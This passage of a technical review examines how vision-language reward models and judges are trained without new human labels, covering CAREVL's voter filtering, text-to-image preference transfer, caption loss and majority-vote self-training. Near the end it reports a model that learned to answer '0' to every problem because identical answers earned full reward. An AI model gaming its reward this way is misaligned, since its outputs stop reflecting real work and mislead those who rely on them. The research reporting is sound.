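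| | Independent votes | Shared error on 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which at least four voters agree | 74% | 91% |
| Wrong labels among high-confidence pairs | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Correct labels after the voters overrule GPT-4o | 95% | 59% |

The shared error makes the voters agree more often, so the filter would appear to improve when it had actually become less accurate. Labels in the high-confidence group stay fairly accurate because GPT-4o can still catch most of the mistakes. Accuracy falls mainly where the voters overrule GPT-4o, and their labels there go from nearly always right to right only slightly more than half the time. If the caption fails on 15% of pairs, the voters are wrong slightly more often than GPT-4o in these cases.

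These percentages are invented, but studies of text judges have found strong dependence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models classified 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges,

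k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For the nine judges it gives 2.18. Five judges with the same correlation would be worth about two.

Using different models as judges only partly reduces their shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open judges are worth 3.51 independent ones, even when they agree unanimously, and reports that neither model family, prompt style nor training seed alone explains the shared errors. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

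All five of CAREVL's voters were trained on the same collection of about 82,000 text pairs, or on data derived from it, so they have more in common than the voters in most panels. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled this collection from public datasets. Dorka built one of the voters, described in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, on top of a Skywork reward model, and used the collection again to train the part that combines its scores. If the collection favours a certain style of response, all five voters probably favour it too.

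The collection also has little to do with images. Nearly three quarters of it is synthetic conversations scored by another reward model, ArmoRM, and almost two thirds of those concern mathematics or programming. Liu, Zeng and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored an 8-billion-parameter model's responses higher than those of much larger models. They attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and manually subtracted a fixed amount from the smaller model's scores. The adjustment affected which pairs entered the collection, but ArmoRM still determined the winner within each pair.

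The voters aren't fully independent of GPT-4o either. According to the Hugging Face page *INF Outcome Reward Model*, GPT-4o rated how much better the chosen response was in each pair used to train this 70-billion-parameter voter. Pairs that GPT-4o considered clear-cut counted ten times as much in the loss as those with a slight difference. GPT-4 labelled another tenth of the Skywork collection. When this voter agrees with GPT-4o, the agreement may partly reflect GPT-4o's earlier ratings.

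GPT-4o can also share mistakes with the models it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. This matters for CAREVL because VLFeedback contains many GPT-4V responses, and voters can't catch a mistake that GPT-4V and GPT-4o share if their caption leaves out the deciding detail.

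The phrase "without human annotations" in CAREVL's abstract is therefore true only in the sense that nobody collected new labels. People had already labelled about 14,000 of the Skywork pairs (17%), and GPT-4o's training also used human preferences.

### What a caption leaves out

*Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives some direct evidence of how well a text reward model judges from a caption. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision described each VL-RewardBench image in relation to its question, and a text reward model received the description. Adding the description raised one reward model's accuracy from 38.9% to 43.8% and another's from 43.0% to 46.7%. On hallucination pairs, the two reached only 37.8% and 40.5%.

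These are hard pairs, so the scores don't show how the same models would do on CAREVL's training data. CAREVL also used five reward models, which were different from these. Still, the descriptions raised scores by less than five points, even though the VLM wrote them to suit the question. A general caption would probably help less, since it has to cover the whole image in a few sentences.

Accuracy seems to suffer most on charts. A caption can give a chart's subject and general trend but rarely the height of every bar. On the chart questions in MLLM-as-a-Judge, CAREVL's training lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 54.3% to 47.2% and Llama's from 67.8% to 51.0%, although both improved a lot on average. Only Qwen2-VL-7B got better at charts, from 22.0% to 51.0%, and all three models ended up close to chance.

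Reasoning hardly improved either. Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 51.1% to 56.3% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs, compared with 70.5% for GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the filter. A short caption doesn't contain enough information to solve the problem, so few reasoning pairs win a clear majority and the model sees too few of them in the first stage. This is plausible, but their ablation gives it little support. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave 55.3% without the filter and 55.0% with it, a difference of one pair. If the filter were the main obstacle, the unfiltered run should have done clearly better.

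A more likely cause is that a 7-billion-parameter model often can't solve the problems it has to judge. The choice of model also matters, since the published averages for LLaVA-OneVision imply a reasoning score of about 61.5%, up from 57.1% before training. Reasoning is the only category that Li, Wei and colleagues didn't build from pairs that small VLMs had misjudged, so its starting score isn't artificially low. The gain of about five points is therefore a better measure of progress than the jump in the overall score.

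The method doesn't allow ties. Five voters can't split evenly, and every 3–2 pair ends up with a winner, even if the two responses are equally good. Dai and colleagues found that CAREVL does worse on the version of MLLM-as-a-Judge that includes ties, and they attribute this to the lack of ties in training. The problem wouldn't show up on VL-RewardBench because its human checkers removed ambiguous pairs. One remedy would be to have GPT-4o judge some of the 3–2 pairs again with a tie allowed. A close vote alone doesn't establish a tie, since it may only mean that the caption was poor.

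CAREVL's written reasons are promoted as an advantage over scalar reward models, but the benchmarks score only its verdicts. In one published example, the judge compares two diagnoses of an X-ray and correctly prefers osteoarthritis. Its stated reason is that the other response misidentifies irregularities in the bone. But its output adds that a full evaluation would need "clearer visual evidence of pathology", so the reason is unconfirmed. Developers who plan to use such reasons as training data would need people, or a stronger model with access to the image, to check a sample of them.

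As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of CAREVL. Later work on judges has moved towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a judge when its verdict matches a known label. Wang, Huo and colleagues point out that this usually requires labelled multimodal preferences, so it faces the same shortage that CAREVL tried to avoid. It also treats all correct verdicts alike unless developers add a separate reward for the reasoning. The best-performing part of CAREVL, however, depends on distinguishing good from poor judgements among those that are correct.

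## Using text preferences in place of multimodal ones

CAREVL used text reward models only to check labels. Other researchers have trained the judge itself on text comparisons, which are far more plentiful than multimodal ones, and then adapted it to images.

The argument for using text preferences is that much of judging isn't visual. Suppose a user asks how many horses are in a photograph, and one response answers "two" while the other digresses for a paragraph and then gives two different counts. Anyone can pick the better response without seeing the photograph. A judge can learn from text alone to value relevance, consistency and sound reasoning, or to prefer a refusal when a request is dangerous. The design of VLMs also helps, because developers usually attach a vision encoder to an existing language model, which compares the responses whether or not there is an image. *Flex-Judge* (2025)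 trains a judge of multimodal outputs on text-only reasoning examples. However, text can't teach a judge what a particular image shows, such as whether a fence is red or blue.

### Merging a text reward model with a vision-language model

One test of the argument needs no further training. Li, Lin and colleagues took a text reward model and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which both derive from the same language model, and combined their weights. In the simplest form of their best method, the language part of the merged model is

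original + λ (VLM − original) + λ (reward model − original),

where each name stands for a set of weights and λ controls how much of each model's later training carries over. The merged model keeps the VLM's vision encoder and the reward model's scoring layer.

On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, the text reward model scored 31.4% by itself, 37.8% with an image caption, and 61.7% after the best merge with a VLM. The same VLM wrote the captions and supplied the vision encoder, so the captions were probably what most limited the caption-based score. Without the image, the merged model's overall accuracy fell from 59.7% to 44.5%.

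The image made no such difference on exam questions. When the merged model chose among eight answers to MMMU-Pro questions, it was right 30.3% of the time with the image and 32.1% without it. That fits the idea that judging reasoning depends mostly on text, but picking at random was right 29.2% of the time, so the model was not much use as a judge with or without the image.

### RoVRM moves from text to images

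In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) trained a scalar reward model in three phases, first on text preferences, then on multimodal preferences with a caption in place of each image, and finally on multimodal preferences with the images. The text preferences came from UltraFeedback, which has more than 340,000 pairs, and the multimodal preferences came from RLAIF-V, which has 83,000. GPT-4o-mini wrote captions for the images that didn't already have human ones.

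Some text preferences are irrelevant to answers about images or conflict with them, so the researchers selected the most useful ones. They calculated how each pair would change the weights of a briefly trained reward model and compressed that change to 8,192 numbers. They then used optimal-transport distance to find the pairs whose effect was closest to that of the next phase's data. A text comparison decided by a factual error might push the weights in a similar direction to the fence pair, while one about rhyme might not. The researchers worked backwards from the image pairs, first selecting the 10,000 caption pairs closest to them and then the 20,000 text pairs closest to those caption pairs.

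Using a reward model trained on image pairs alone to pick the best of eight responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 66.7 to 73.6. Using RoVRM instead raised it to 82.0. On AMBER, the hallucination rate fell from 37.1% to 29.0% with the first reward model and to 23.9% with RoVRM.

GPT-4 both labelled UltraFeedback and graded LLaVA-Bench, so RoVRM may have learned GPT-4's preferences. However, two human evaluators also preferred its choices on LLaVA-Bench, by 27 to 12 with 21 ties, so the improvement is probably real.

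Text contributed more than captions. The LLaVA-Bench score was 71.3 without the text phase and 78.0 without the caption phase. Careful selection mattered less on this test, since training on all the data still gave 80.6. The order of training mattered a great deal. Mixing the three kinds of data in a single run gave only 74.1.

After the text phase, training on 5,000 image pairs worked about as well as training on all 83,000 without that phase. Using no image pairs gave worse results, particularly in reinforcement learning with the reward model.

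### MSRL, stage by stage

MSRL (March 2026) applies the same idea to a generative judge and uses twenty times as many text pairs. Wang, Huo and colleagues first fine-tuned InternVL3.5, an open VLM, on 40,000 text comparisons with written reasons. This taught it the output format, reasoning followed by A or B.

The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 400,000 text preferences. The model writes eight judgements of each pair. A judgement earns one point for following the format and one for matching the label, and training reinforces the judgements that score above the average of the eight. If all eight follow the format and six are right, the average is 1.75, so a right judgement is 0.25 above it and a wrong one 0.75 below. When all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the pair. The researchers froze the vision encoder and the layers that connect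 it to the language model, because text contains no information that could improve them.

In the second stage, the researchers replaced the images and videos in about 19,400 existing multimodal pairs with captions written by GPT-5, then continued reinforcement learning on these pairs. The data also include comparisons of generated images and videos, so the model receives an extra reward of 0.2 for correctly naming the type of task before judging. The researchers mixed in some of the earlier text pairs to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned. They report in the appendix that training on captions alone clearly degraded performance, but their table shows 74.6% without text pairs and 75.5% with the best mixture.

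Next, the researchers use the caption-reading model to train a version that sees the image. The caption-reading model writes several judgements of each pair, and the researchers take the majority verdict. Among the judgements that match this verdict and follow the format, they keep the one in which the model is most confident. They then use supervised fine-tuning to train the second version to write the caption and this judgement when given the image. This step doesn't use the original label, so if a vague caption leads to the wrong majority verdict, the second version learns that mistake. Since GPT-5 wrote the captions, it also learns to describe images more like GPT-5, a benefit unrelated to text preferences.

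The last stage is reinforcement learning on about 20,000 multimodal pairs, with the images and videos restored. Only 8,000 of these pairs compare text responses about an image.

The table gives accuracy on VL-RewardBench in per cent. The comparison models learned from the same multimodal pairs but had no text stage.

| Model and training | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
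| 8B, multimodal pairs only | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| 8B, all MSRL stages | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| 8B, without the text stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| 8B, without reinforcement learning on captions | 73.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 8B, without distillation | 72.4 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| 8B, without the last stage | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| 4B, multimodal pairs only | 56.6 | 65.4 | 59.4 | 60.5 |
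| 4B, all MSRL stages | 62.4 | 80.5 | 66.3 | 69.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter model gains 9.3 points on the macro average. Weighting the categories by their number of pairs gives a smaller gain of 6.4 points, from 70.4% to 76.8%, because the biggest improvement is in the smallest category.

The comparison model also lacked reinforcement learning and written reasoning, so text can't account for the whole difference. The run without the text stage is a better comparison, and it scored 7.1 points lower. That gap may still overstate the stage's contribution, since the run also skipped the fine-tuning that teaches the output format. Each of the other stages adds between 1.6 and 3.3 points.

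On Multimodal RewardBench, the 8B model's average rose from 76.2% to 80.5%. Its safety score rose from 84.3% to 96.4%, which accounts for about 70% of that gain. Its score on short visual questions rose by only 1.3 points, though it started at 87.3%, and its combined score for general and reasoning pairs fell by 1.5 points.

Wang, Huo and colleagues found gains at every size they tried, from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and write that larger models benefit more. But the macro gains for the two sizes in the table are nearly the same, at 9.2 points for the 4B model and 9.3 for the 8B. They also got substantial improvements with only 5,000 multimodal pairs in the last stage, much as in RoVRM.

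### The labels that remain

MSRL still depends on existing labels, some of which came from people. Human annotators labelled HelpSteer3, the source of the 40,000 examples with reasons, and the caption pairs keep the labels that came with their images. A developer working on a specialised subject such as X-rays, where there may be few text comparisons and no multimodal ones, still faces most of the labelling problem.

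One problem with keeping those labels is that the model is rewarded for choosing "red" even if the caption leaves out the fence's colour. From this pair, it can learn only that red fences are common or that responses worded a certain way tend to be preferred.

### How much a caption loses

Captions lose a good deal of the information in an image, even when a capable model writes them. In a test from *Read Before You Use* (2026), 245 stored images each contained enough information to answer a question. When captions replaced the images, 60.8% of those written by GPT-4o-mini and 67.3% of those written by Qwen3-VL-4B still contained enough. The missing details were often small but decisive, such as which dates on a whiteboard someone had crossed out. GPT-4o-mini also wrote RoVRM's captions.

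Text is also a poor substitute for images when questions involve spatial relations. In *MindCube* (2025), replacing images with brief captions lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy on spatial questions by 12.91%. Detailed captions focused on object positions reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it.

Hallucinations are also hard to detect from a caption, because captions rarely list what is absent. If one response mentions a dog and the caption doesn't, the dog may be invented or the caption may have left it out. The judge can safely penalize the response for the dog only if the caption is known to be complete.

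Better captions help. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a text model with 8 billion parameters answered more than 75% of a set of visual reasoning questions correctly when given captions from VLMs with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The paper still advises against replacing images with text during training, because text can't improve the vision encoder.

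MSRL is an even stronger counterexample. When Wang, Huo and colleagues replaced VL-RewardBench's images with GPT-5's captions, their judge got 75.5% right, almost the same as the finished model's macro average with the images. Either the captions included most of the details needed to choose between responses, or the judge had learned to find clues in the responses themselves. Testing the judge without images or captions would help distinguish these explanations.

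Developers can check a captioning model before relying on it. *CaptionQA* (2025) has a text-only model answer multiple-choice questions using only the caption, with about 50 questions per image on average across 657 images. For preference data, the most useful questions would be about details that differ between the two responses.

### Hallucination is where text preferences help least

If a judge can't learn to check details from text, judges trained on text should do worst on hallucination. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test, training the same VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as a scalar reward model on one dataset at a time. The table shows accuracy in per cent on short visual questions from Multimodal RewardBench and on two categories of VL-RewardBench.

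| Training data | Type | Short visual questions | General | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Multimodal | 79.5 | 71.7 | 92.4 |
| MMPR | Multimodal | 84.0 | 80.0 | 95.5 |
| R1-Reward | Multimodal | 84.1 | 79.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-3 | Text | 83.0 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Olmo-2 | Text | 85.6 | 72.5 | 57.6 |
| UltraFeedback, clearest pairs | Text | 85.8 | 56.9 | 62.6 |
| Mixture of other text sets | Text | 83.8 | 75.5 | 61.6 |

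On short visual questions, text preference data worked as well as multimodal data. The underlying VLM already processes images well enough to answer many of these questions, so it mainly has to learn to compare two answers. But on hallucination, even the best text set scored nearly 16 points below the worst multimodal one. Overlap between the multimodal sets' sources and the benchmark's may inflate their scores, as with CAREVL, but is unlikely to explain such a consistent gap.

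Reasoning may transfer less well from text to multimodal tasks than the argument for text preferences implies. The published reasoning scores for the text sets exactly equal the mean of the scores in the other two VL-RewardBench categories, which looks like a spreadsheet mistake. The averages that Zhang, Yang and colleagues give elsewhere imply reasoning scores of 42% to 60% for the text sets, compared with 55% to 69% for the multimodal sets.

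MSRL's results are less consistent. In the 8B model, the text stage adds 12.7 points on general requests but only 4.8 on hallucination. Without the last stage, the model is 13.6 points ahead of the comparison model on general requests but only level with it on hallucination. This would be expected if training on text improves general judgments of quality, while training on real images improves the model's ability to check responses against the image.

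The 4B model shows the opposite pattern. Its hallucination score improves most, by 15.1 points, and ends up above the 8B model's. The smaller comparison model was much worse on hallucination, which left more room to improve. Writing a caption before judging may also have made the 4B model attend more closely to the image. Wang, Huo and colleagues removed stages only from the 8B model, so it isn't clear how much of the 4B model's gain came from text, the captions or the real multimodal pairs.

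## Letting a model write and judge its own pairs

Text preferences still need a source of labels unless the rejected response is a damaged copy of the chosen one, in which case the order is known in advance. Li, Fan and colleagues made their horse pair this way, by swapping a word.

This works only if the original description is right about the changed detail. Suppose a model gives the fence's colour correctly in 80% of its descriptions, and when it is wrong, changing the colour corrects the mistake one time in five. Then 80% of the pairs have the right order, 4% have it reversed and 16% compare two wrong colours.

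A model can also produce the worse response itself, which allows more varied and more plausible errors than swapping one word by rule.

### Three methods from 2024

In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4V to write the rejected answers. Their method, POVID, takes 17,000 answers from LLaVA's training data and treats them as correct. GPT-4V then introduces errors by adding objects that often appear in such scenes, changing how objects relate to each other, or altering attributes such as colour. In one example, the preferred description has two men in a small boat, and the rejected version gives them fishing poles.

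POVID also gets rejected responses from the model being trained. The model sees a noisy copy of the image and, at each point in the correct answer, picks its most likely next word. In a picture of a knife and a plate, moderate noise makes "fork" more likely than "plate" after "knife and", because the model falls back on what usually goes together. LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs score, where lower is better, fell from 66.8 to 50.4 with noisy images alone, to 39.6 with GPT-4V's edits alone, and to 31.8 with both. (Whether a reward model trained on such edits learns to check the image is a separate question.)

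In *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs without GPT-4V. In their method, SeVa, LLaVA-1.5 answers the same question about an image and a distorted copy of it. The answer for the clean image becomes the chosen response, and the answer for the distorted copy becomes the rejected one. Dropping pairs with identical answers reduced the set from 16,000 pairs to about 8,000.

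SeVa damages only the image, so the second answer may be as good as the first. A mirrored photograph of the horses still shows a red fence. Yet pairs made by randomly flipping images raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MM-Vet, a set of visual questions graded by GPT-4, from 30.5 to 33.7. One likely reason is that the training questions came from datasets about text in images, and mirrored text is hard to read. Moderate noise raised the score to 37.2, but strong noise raised it only to 34.6. Zhu and colleagues conclude that rejected answers should be wrong but not obviously so.

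The method of Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, damages nothing. LLaVA-1.5 writes several candidates for each sentence of a response, and each sentence s gets the score

R(s) = λ R_I(s) + (1 − λ) R_T(s).

R_T is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. R_I measures how well the sentence matches the image according to CLIP, a separate model that compares images with text. λ sets the balance between the two. The method continues from the highest- and lowest-scoring sentences, and the finished responses with the highest and lowest total scores become the pair. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, then writes new ones.

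Here the rejected response is worse only according to the two scores, so the ranking of the pair is an estimate. The scores worked much better together than separately. The 7-billion-parameter model's average over the benchmarks rose from 66.6 to 68.5 with R_T alone, to 67.5 with R_I alone and to 72.4 with both. The formula also favors longer responses, because no sentence can score below zero and extra sentences therefore never lower the total.

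All three methods train the model that answers questions. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) instead trains a text-only judge, using pairs in which the better response is known. A model writes one good response and one intended to be worse, judges the pair, and trains on the judgements that pick the good response.

### How the self-improving judge gets its pairs

Lin and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Washington, adapted this loop to images. They used Llama-3.2-11B-Vision to write the responses, damage them and judge the pairs. The images and about 100,000 prompts came from the training data of LLaVA-OneVision, with at most 10,000 from any one source. The method needs existing questions but no preference labels or reference answers.

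For open questions, such as requests for a description, the model writes two responses. One is kept unchanged as the chosen response. The model then rewrites the other, changing one or two details but keeping its length and style. Some prompts ask for the change near the beginning and others near the middle or end, so the judge can't learn to check only one part of a response. For captions, the prompts also vary the length and include examples in the styles of ChatGPT, Claude and other models, since the judge would otherwise be trained only on Llama's style.

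The rejected response is therefore a damaged copy of a different response from the chosen one, which weakens the guarantee that it is worse. If each response is equally likely to contain zero, one or two errors, and the rewrite adds one more, the rejected response is worse 67% of the time, equally bad 22% and better 11%. A damaged copy of the chosen response would always be worse. The prompts also ask for "alternative" details, not wrong ones, so some rewrites may still fit the image. Lin and colleagues don't report how often the expected order is right.

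For closed questions, which have a short answer such as a number or a letter, the model answers 16 times. If at least five answers are identical, the most common one becomes the chosen response and a different answer, picked at random, becomes the rejected one. This is a form of majority voting, although five out of 16 is well short of a majority. Lin and colleagues found that a threshold of three gave similar results but needed more training data, while a threshold of eight left too few pairs.

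The threshold filters out very little on multiple-choice questions. With four options, the only way for 16 answers not to include five that agree is to split evenly, with four for each option. A model that guesses at random would produce that split about 1.5% of the time, so it would pass the threshold on nearly all questions. The threshold is much stricter for questions with numerical answers, because wrong answers can take many different values.

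### One pair through the loop

One published pair describes a red double-decker bus. The chosen caption calls the bus red, and the rejected one calls it blue. The chosen caption also mentions parked cars and tall white buildings, while the rejected one instead mentions people on the pavement.

The judge receives the image, the request and both captions, writes a comparison and ends with A or B. It then judges the pair again with the captions swapped. If it prefers the red caption both times, its reasoning and verdict go into the training set. If it prefers whichever caption comes first, one verdict is wrong and the pair is excluded for that round. Supervised fine-tuning on the kept judgements produces a new judge, which evaluates pairs in the next round.

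The filter checks the verdict but not the reasoning behind it. In the first round, the judge preferred the caption that called the bus red because it was more detailed, and even wrote that the other caption accurately identified the bus as blue. By the third round, the judge gave the colour as red and identified "blue" as a mistake. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, reasoning from later rounds was better in 11 (55%) and reasoning from early rounds in two (10%), so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

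The share of pairs that passed the filter rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round. A judge that chose at random for each verdict would pass 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first response would pass none. The initial 19% therefore suggests that position strongly affected the judge's choices. Some of the early training examples were probably also lucky guesses accompanied by a justification.

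### Four rounds of training

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first three columns are the categories of VL-RewardBench, and the last two are macro averages.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.7 | 30.4 | 54.9 | 38.3 | 49.9 |
| Round 1 | 39.8 | 36.2 | 59.6 | 45.2 | 51.9 |
| Round 2 | 45.3 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
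| Round 3 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 61.2 | 48.8 | 53.8 |
| Round 4 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 59.6 | 53.8 | 53.9 |

The final VL-RewardBench score is 0.51 in the paper's abstract but 0.538 in its table. The choice of average doesn't explain the difference, since weighting the categories by size gives 0.533.

The large gain on VL-RewardBench, 15.5 points, mostly brings the judge from well below chance to slightly above it. Lin and colleagues emphasise that the judge often outperforms much larger models, but on the macro average it is level with Llama-3.2-90B (53.9%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (53.6%), and well behind GPT-4o (62.4%). It beats GPT-4o on general requests, but by only about two pairs out of 183.

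CAREVL raised the same Llama model's overall score above 68.7%. A developer who can use another model's labels would probably get a better judge that way, even allowing for the overlap between CAREVL's training data and the benchmark.

On Multimodal RewardBench, the score on short visual questions rose from 56.5% to 68.9%, which accounts for about three fifths of the overall gain. These questions resemble the closed questions in the training data. The reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points.

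The scores also fluctuate between rounds. Accuracy on hallucination fell by 10.3 points in the third round, or about 77 pairs, which is too many to attribute to chance in the test set. Lin and colleagues describe the gains in this category and in general requests as monotonic, but both fell in that round. They stopped training when benchmark scores levelled off, so human-checked labels helped determine when training ended. Someone without a labelled test set might have stopped at the third round, with a VL-RewardBench score five points lower.

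The whole process took about 400 hours on H100 GPUs. Lin and colleagues estimate that equivalent human labels would cost $500,000 to $1 million, or $5 to $10 for each of the 100,000 prompts. They put the cost of GPT-4 labels at $5,000 to $10,000. Human comparisons for LLaVA-RLHF cost 30 cents each, so the saving over human labels is probably smaller than Lin and colleagues suggest.

### Why majority answers beat known correct ones

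The source datasets include correct answers to the closed questions, so Lin and colleagues compared majority-vote pairs with pairs in which the chosen response matches the correct answer and the rejected one doesn't. Surprisingly, the majority-vote pairs worked better, by an average of 8.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning category and 9.5% on Multimodal RewardBench's short visual questions.

Part of the reason is that more majority-vote pairs pass the filter. Suppose a photograph shows seven horses, and the model answers "six" nine times, "seven" four times and something else three times. Majority voting marks "six" as chosen. The judge started out as the same model, so it will probably count six as well, and the filter keeps the pair. If the known answer decides the label instead, "seven" is marked as chosen, and the filter removes the pair because the judge's count doesn't match.

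To measure the effect of volume, Lin and colleagues cut the majority-vote set to the size of the known-answer set. Performance fell but remained better than with known answers, so volume explains only part of the advantage. They show the results in a chart without stating how much of the advantage disappeared.

It is surprising that the extra pairs help, because many of them probably have the wrong answer marked as chosen. Both methods tend to produce the same kind of pair when the majority answer is right, so they differ mainly on questions the model usually gets wrong.

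Lin and colleagues suggest that a correct label doesn't guarantee good reasoning. In their example, one response adds an extra zero when copying a long number from an image. The judge correctly prefers the other response, but only because that response describes the font and layout. This may happen more often with known answers that the model rarely reaches itself, since a judge that can't work out why an answer is right has to choose it for some other reason. But bad reasoning can also pass without known answers, as in the bus example.

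The result is too limited to justify ignoring correct answers when they are available. On VL-RewardBench's reasoning category, a relative difference of 8.6% is roughly 16 pairs. Developers could also use known answers to remove pairs whose majority answer is wrong and keep the rest of the method unchanged. Lin and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### Safety and unfamiliar images

The judge's safety score on Multimodal RewardBench barely rose, from 31.7% to 32.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to their training data, since they never asked the model to write biased or toxic responses. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) points more specifically to the test cases, where the answer labeled as better is always "Unclear". For example, a question might ask which of two strangers in a photograph is richer,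 which the image can't show. The judge preferred a definite answer about two thirds of the time.

The training pairs do little to correct this. The altered descriptions are as definite as the originals, and "unclear" can win a vote only if the model already gives that answer often. A developer could add questions that can't be answered from the image and pair "unclear" with an invented answer. The developer would again know in advance which answer is better.

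Accuracy on captions from NoCaps, one of the datasets in Multimodal RewardBench, fell from 58% to 52%. On VisIT-Bench, which contains more varied instructions, it rose from 54% to 64%. Lin and colleagues think accuracy fell on NoCaps because its images show a wider range of objects than their training images. This is plausible, and they could check it by adding images from the same source as NoCaps to the training set. But the judge may also have learned to favour a kind of caption that is less accurate on NoCaps.

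### How a wrong majority reinforces itself

Majority voting strengthens consistent mistakes, as it does when a judge votes repeatedly on a hard pair. In the self-improving judge, a wrong majority answer can pass the filter because the model and the judge tend to misread images in the same way. Suppose an image shows seven horses, but most of the 16 answers give six. If the judge also counts six, it will prefer that answer in both orders, and training will reinforce its faulty reasoning. If it counts seven, the filter will remove its correct reasoning because its verdict doesn't match the label.

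When the label is right, the filter has the same drawback as discarding low-confidence pairs. A judge that can't tell a red fence from a brown one at dusk will usually fail in at least one order, so the filter discards the pair. Some of these pairs start to pass as the judge improves, but 57% still failed in the fourth round. The judge therefore improves mainly on comparisons it can already make.

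In the published method, the original model writes the answers in every round, which limits the damage because the judge's mistakes don't affect the next set of answers. Methods that use majority votes to train the answering model lack this protection, because rewarding answers that match the majority makes the same answer more common in the next vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this reward, the probability of the most likely answer approaches one, whether or not it is correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) states that voting helps only if the majority is more accurate than a single answer.

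*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. A text model trained on science problems learned to give "0" as its final answer to every problem shown, even after working out the correct result, because identical answers earned the full reward.

The effect of majority-vote training varies across VLMs. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Judge Themselves* that it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on MathVision, a mathematics benchmark, from 25.0% to 27.5%. It lowered the accuracy of the much weaker Qwen2-VL-2B from 12.8% to 9.6%, as might be expected when most majority answers are wrong. But it also lowered the accuracy of the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B, from 53.0% to 51.7%.

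Wu and colleagues instead reward each answer in proportion to how often it occurs, then raise or lower that reward according to a score from a frozen copy of the starting model. A common answer with poor reasoning can then earn less than a rarer one with good reasoning. This method raised the two Qwen2 models (Qwen2.5 included) to 16.3% and 30.9%, and Qwen3-VL-8B to 53.5%. Because the judge is frozen, it doesn't drift as the policy changes, but it also keeps any mistakes it started with.

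### Labels over several rounds

Labels can also get worse as training continues. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained one copy of a VLM to write questions about unlabelled images and another to answer them, using the majority answer as the label. Another model estimated that 72% of the labels were correct in the first round, 65% in the second and 61% in the third. The questions also got harder, and the method rewards questions that split the answers evenly, where a vote is least reliable. The answering model still improved from 39% to 49% on the first set of questions, so labels don't have to be very accurate to be useful.

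VisPlay keeps only questions on which 25% to 75% of the answers agree, and *RISE* (2026) uses a range of 30% to 80%. These limits remove questions that are too easy or produce scattered answers, but a question still passes if 60% of its answers agree on the same wrong one.

In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) had people check the labels on 500 generated questions. They found that 24% of the majority-vote labels and 18% of the labels chosen by a model judge were wrong. In one example, three of five answers gave the number of mugs as two when the picture showed only one.

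Their own method, VQS, replaces the vote with a calculation. A VLM lists the objects in a photograph, the values in a chart or the arrows in a diagram. A fixed program uses this list to write a question and compute its answer, for instance by counting the mugs. The VLM then checks each fact the program used by answering a separate yes/no question about it. People found 94% of the resulting answers correct, but VQS kept only 76% of the questions, while majority voting kept 92%.

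VQS raised Qwen3-VL-2B's average over ten benchmarks from 59.2 to 62.4 after one round, and by a total of 3.8 points after three. The best earlier self-training method gained 1.0 point. The improvement depended on accurate records. When Heakl and colleagues skipped the step that trains the model to write them, 13% of the answers were wrong and the average fell to 58.0, below the original 59.2.

VQS trains a model to answer questions, but its computed answers could also serve as the chosen responses in preference pairs. They would probably be most useful for reasoning. Questions about differences between chart values brought a gain of 7.4 points, compared with 0.4 for questions about attributes such as colour and −0.2 for questions about whether an object was present. Heakl and colleagues think the model could already answer the two simpler kinds reliably. The same model writes the record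 and checks it, so a misread colour can pass both steps, as it can when OmniLMM labels its own responses.

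## Editing captions and checking the model's own outputs

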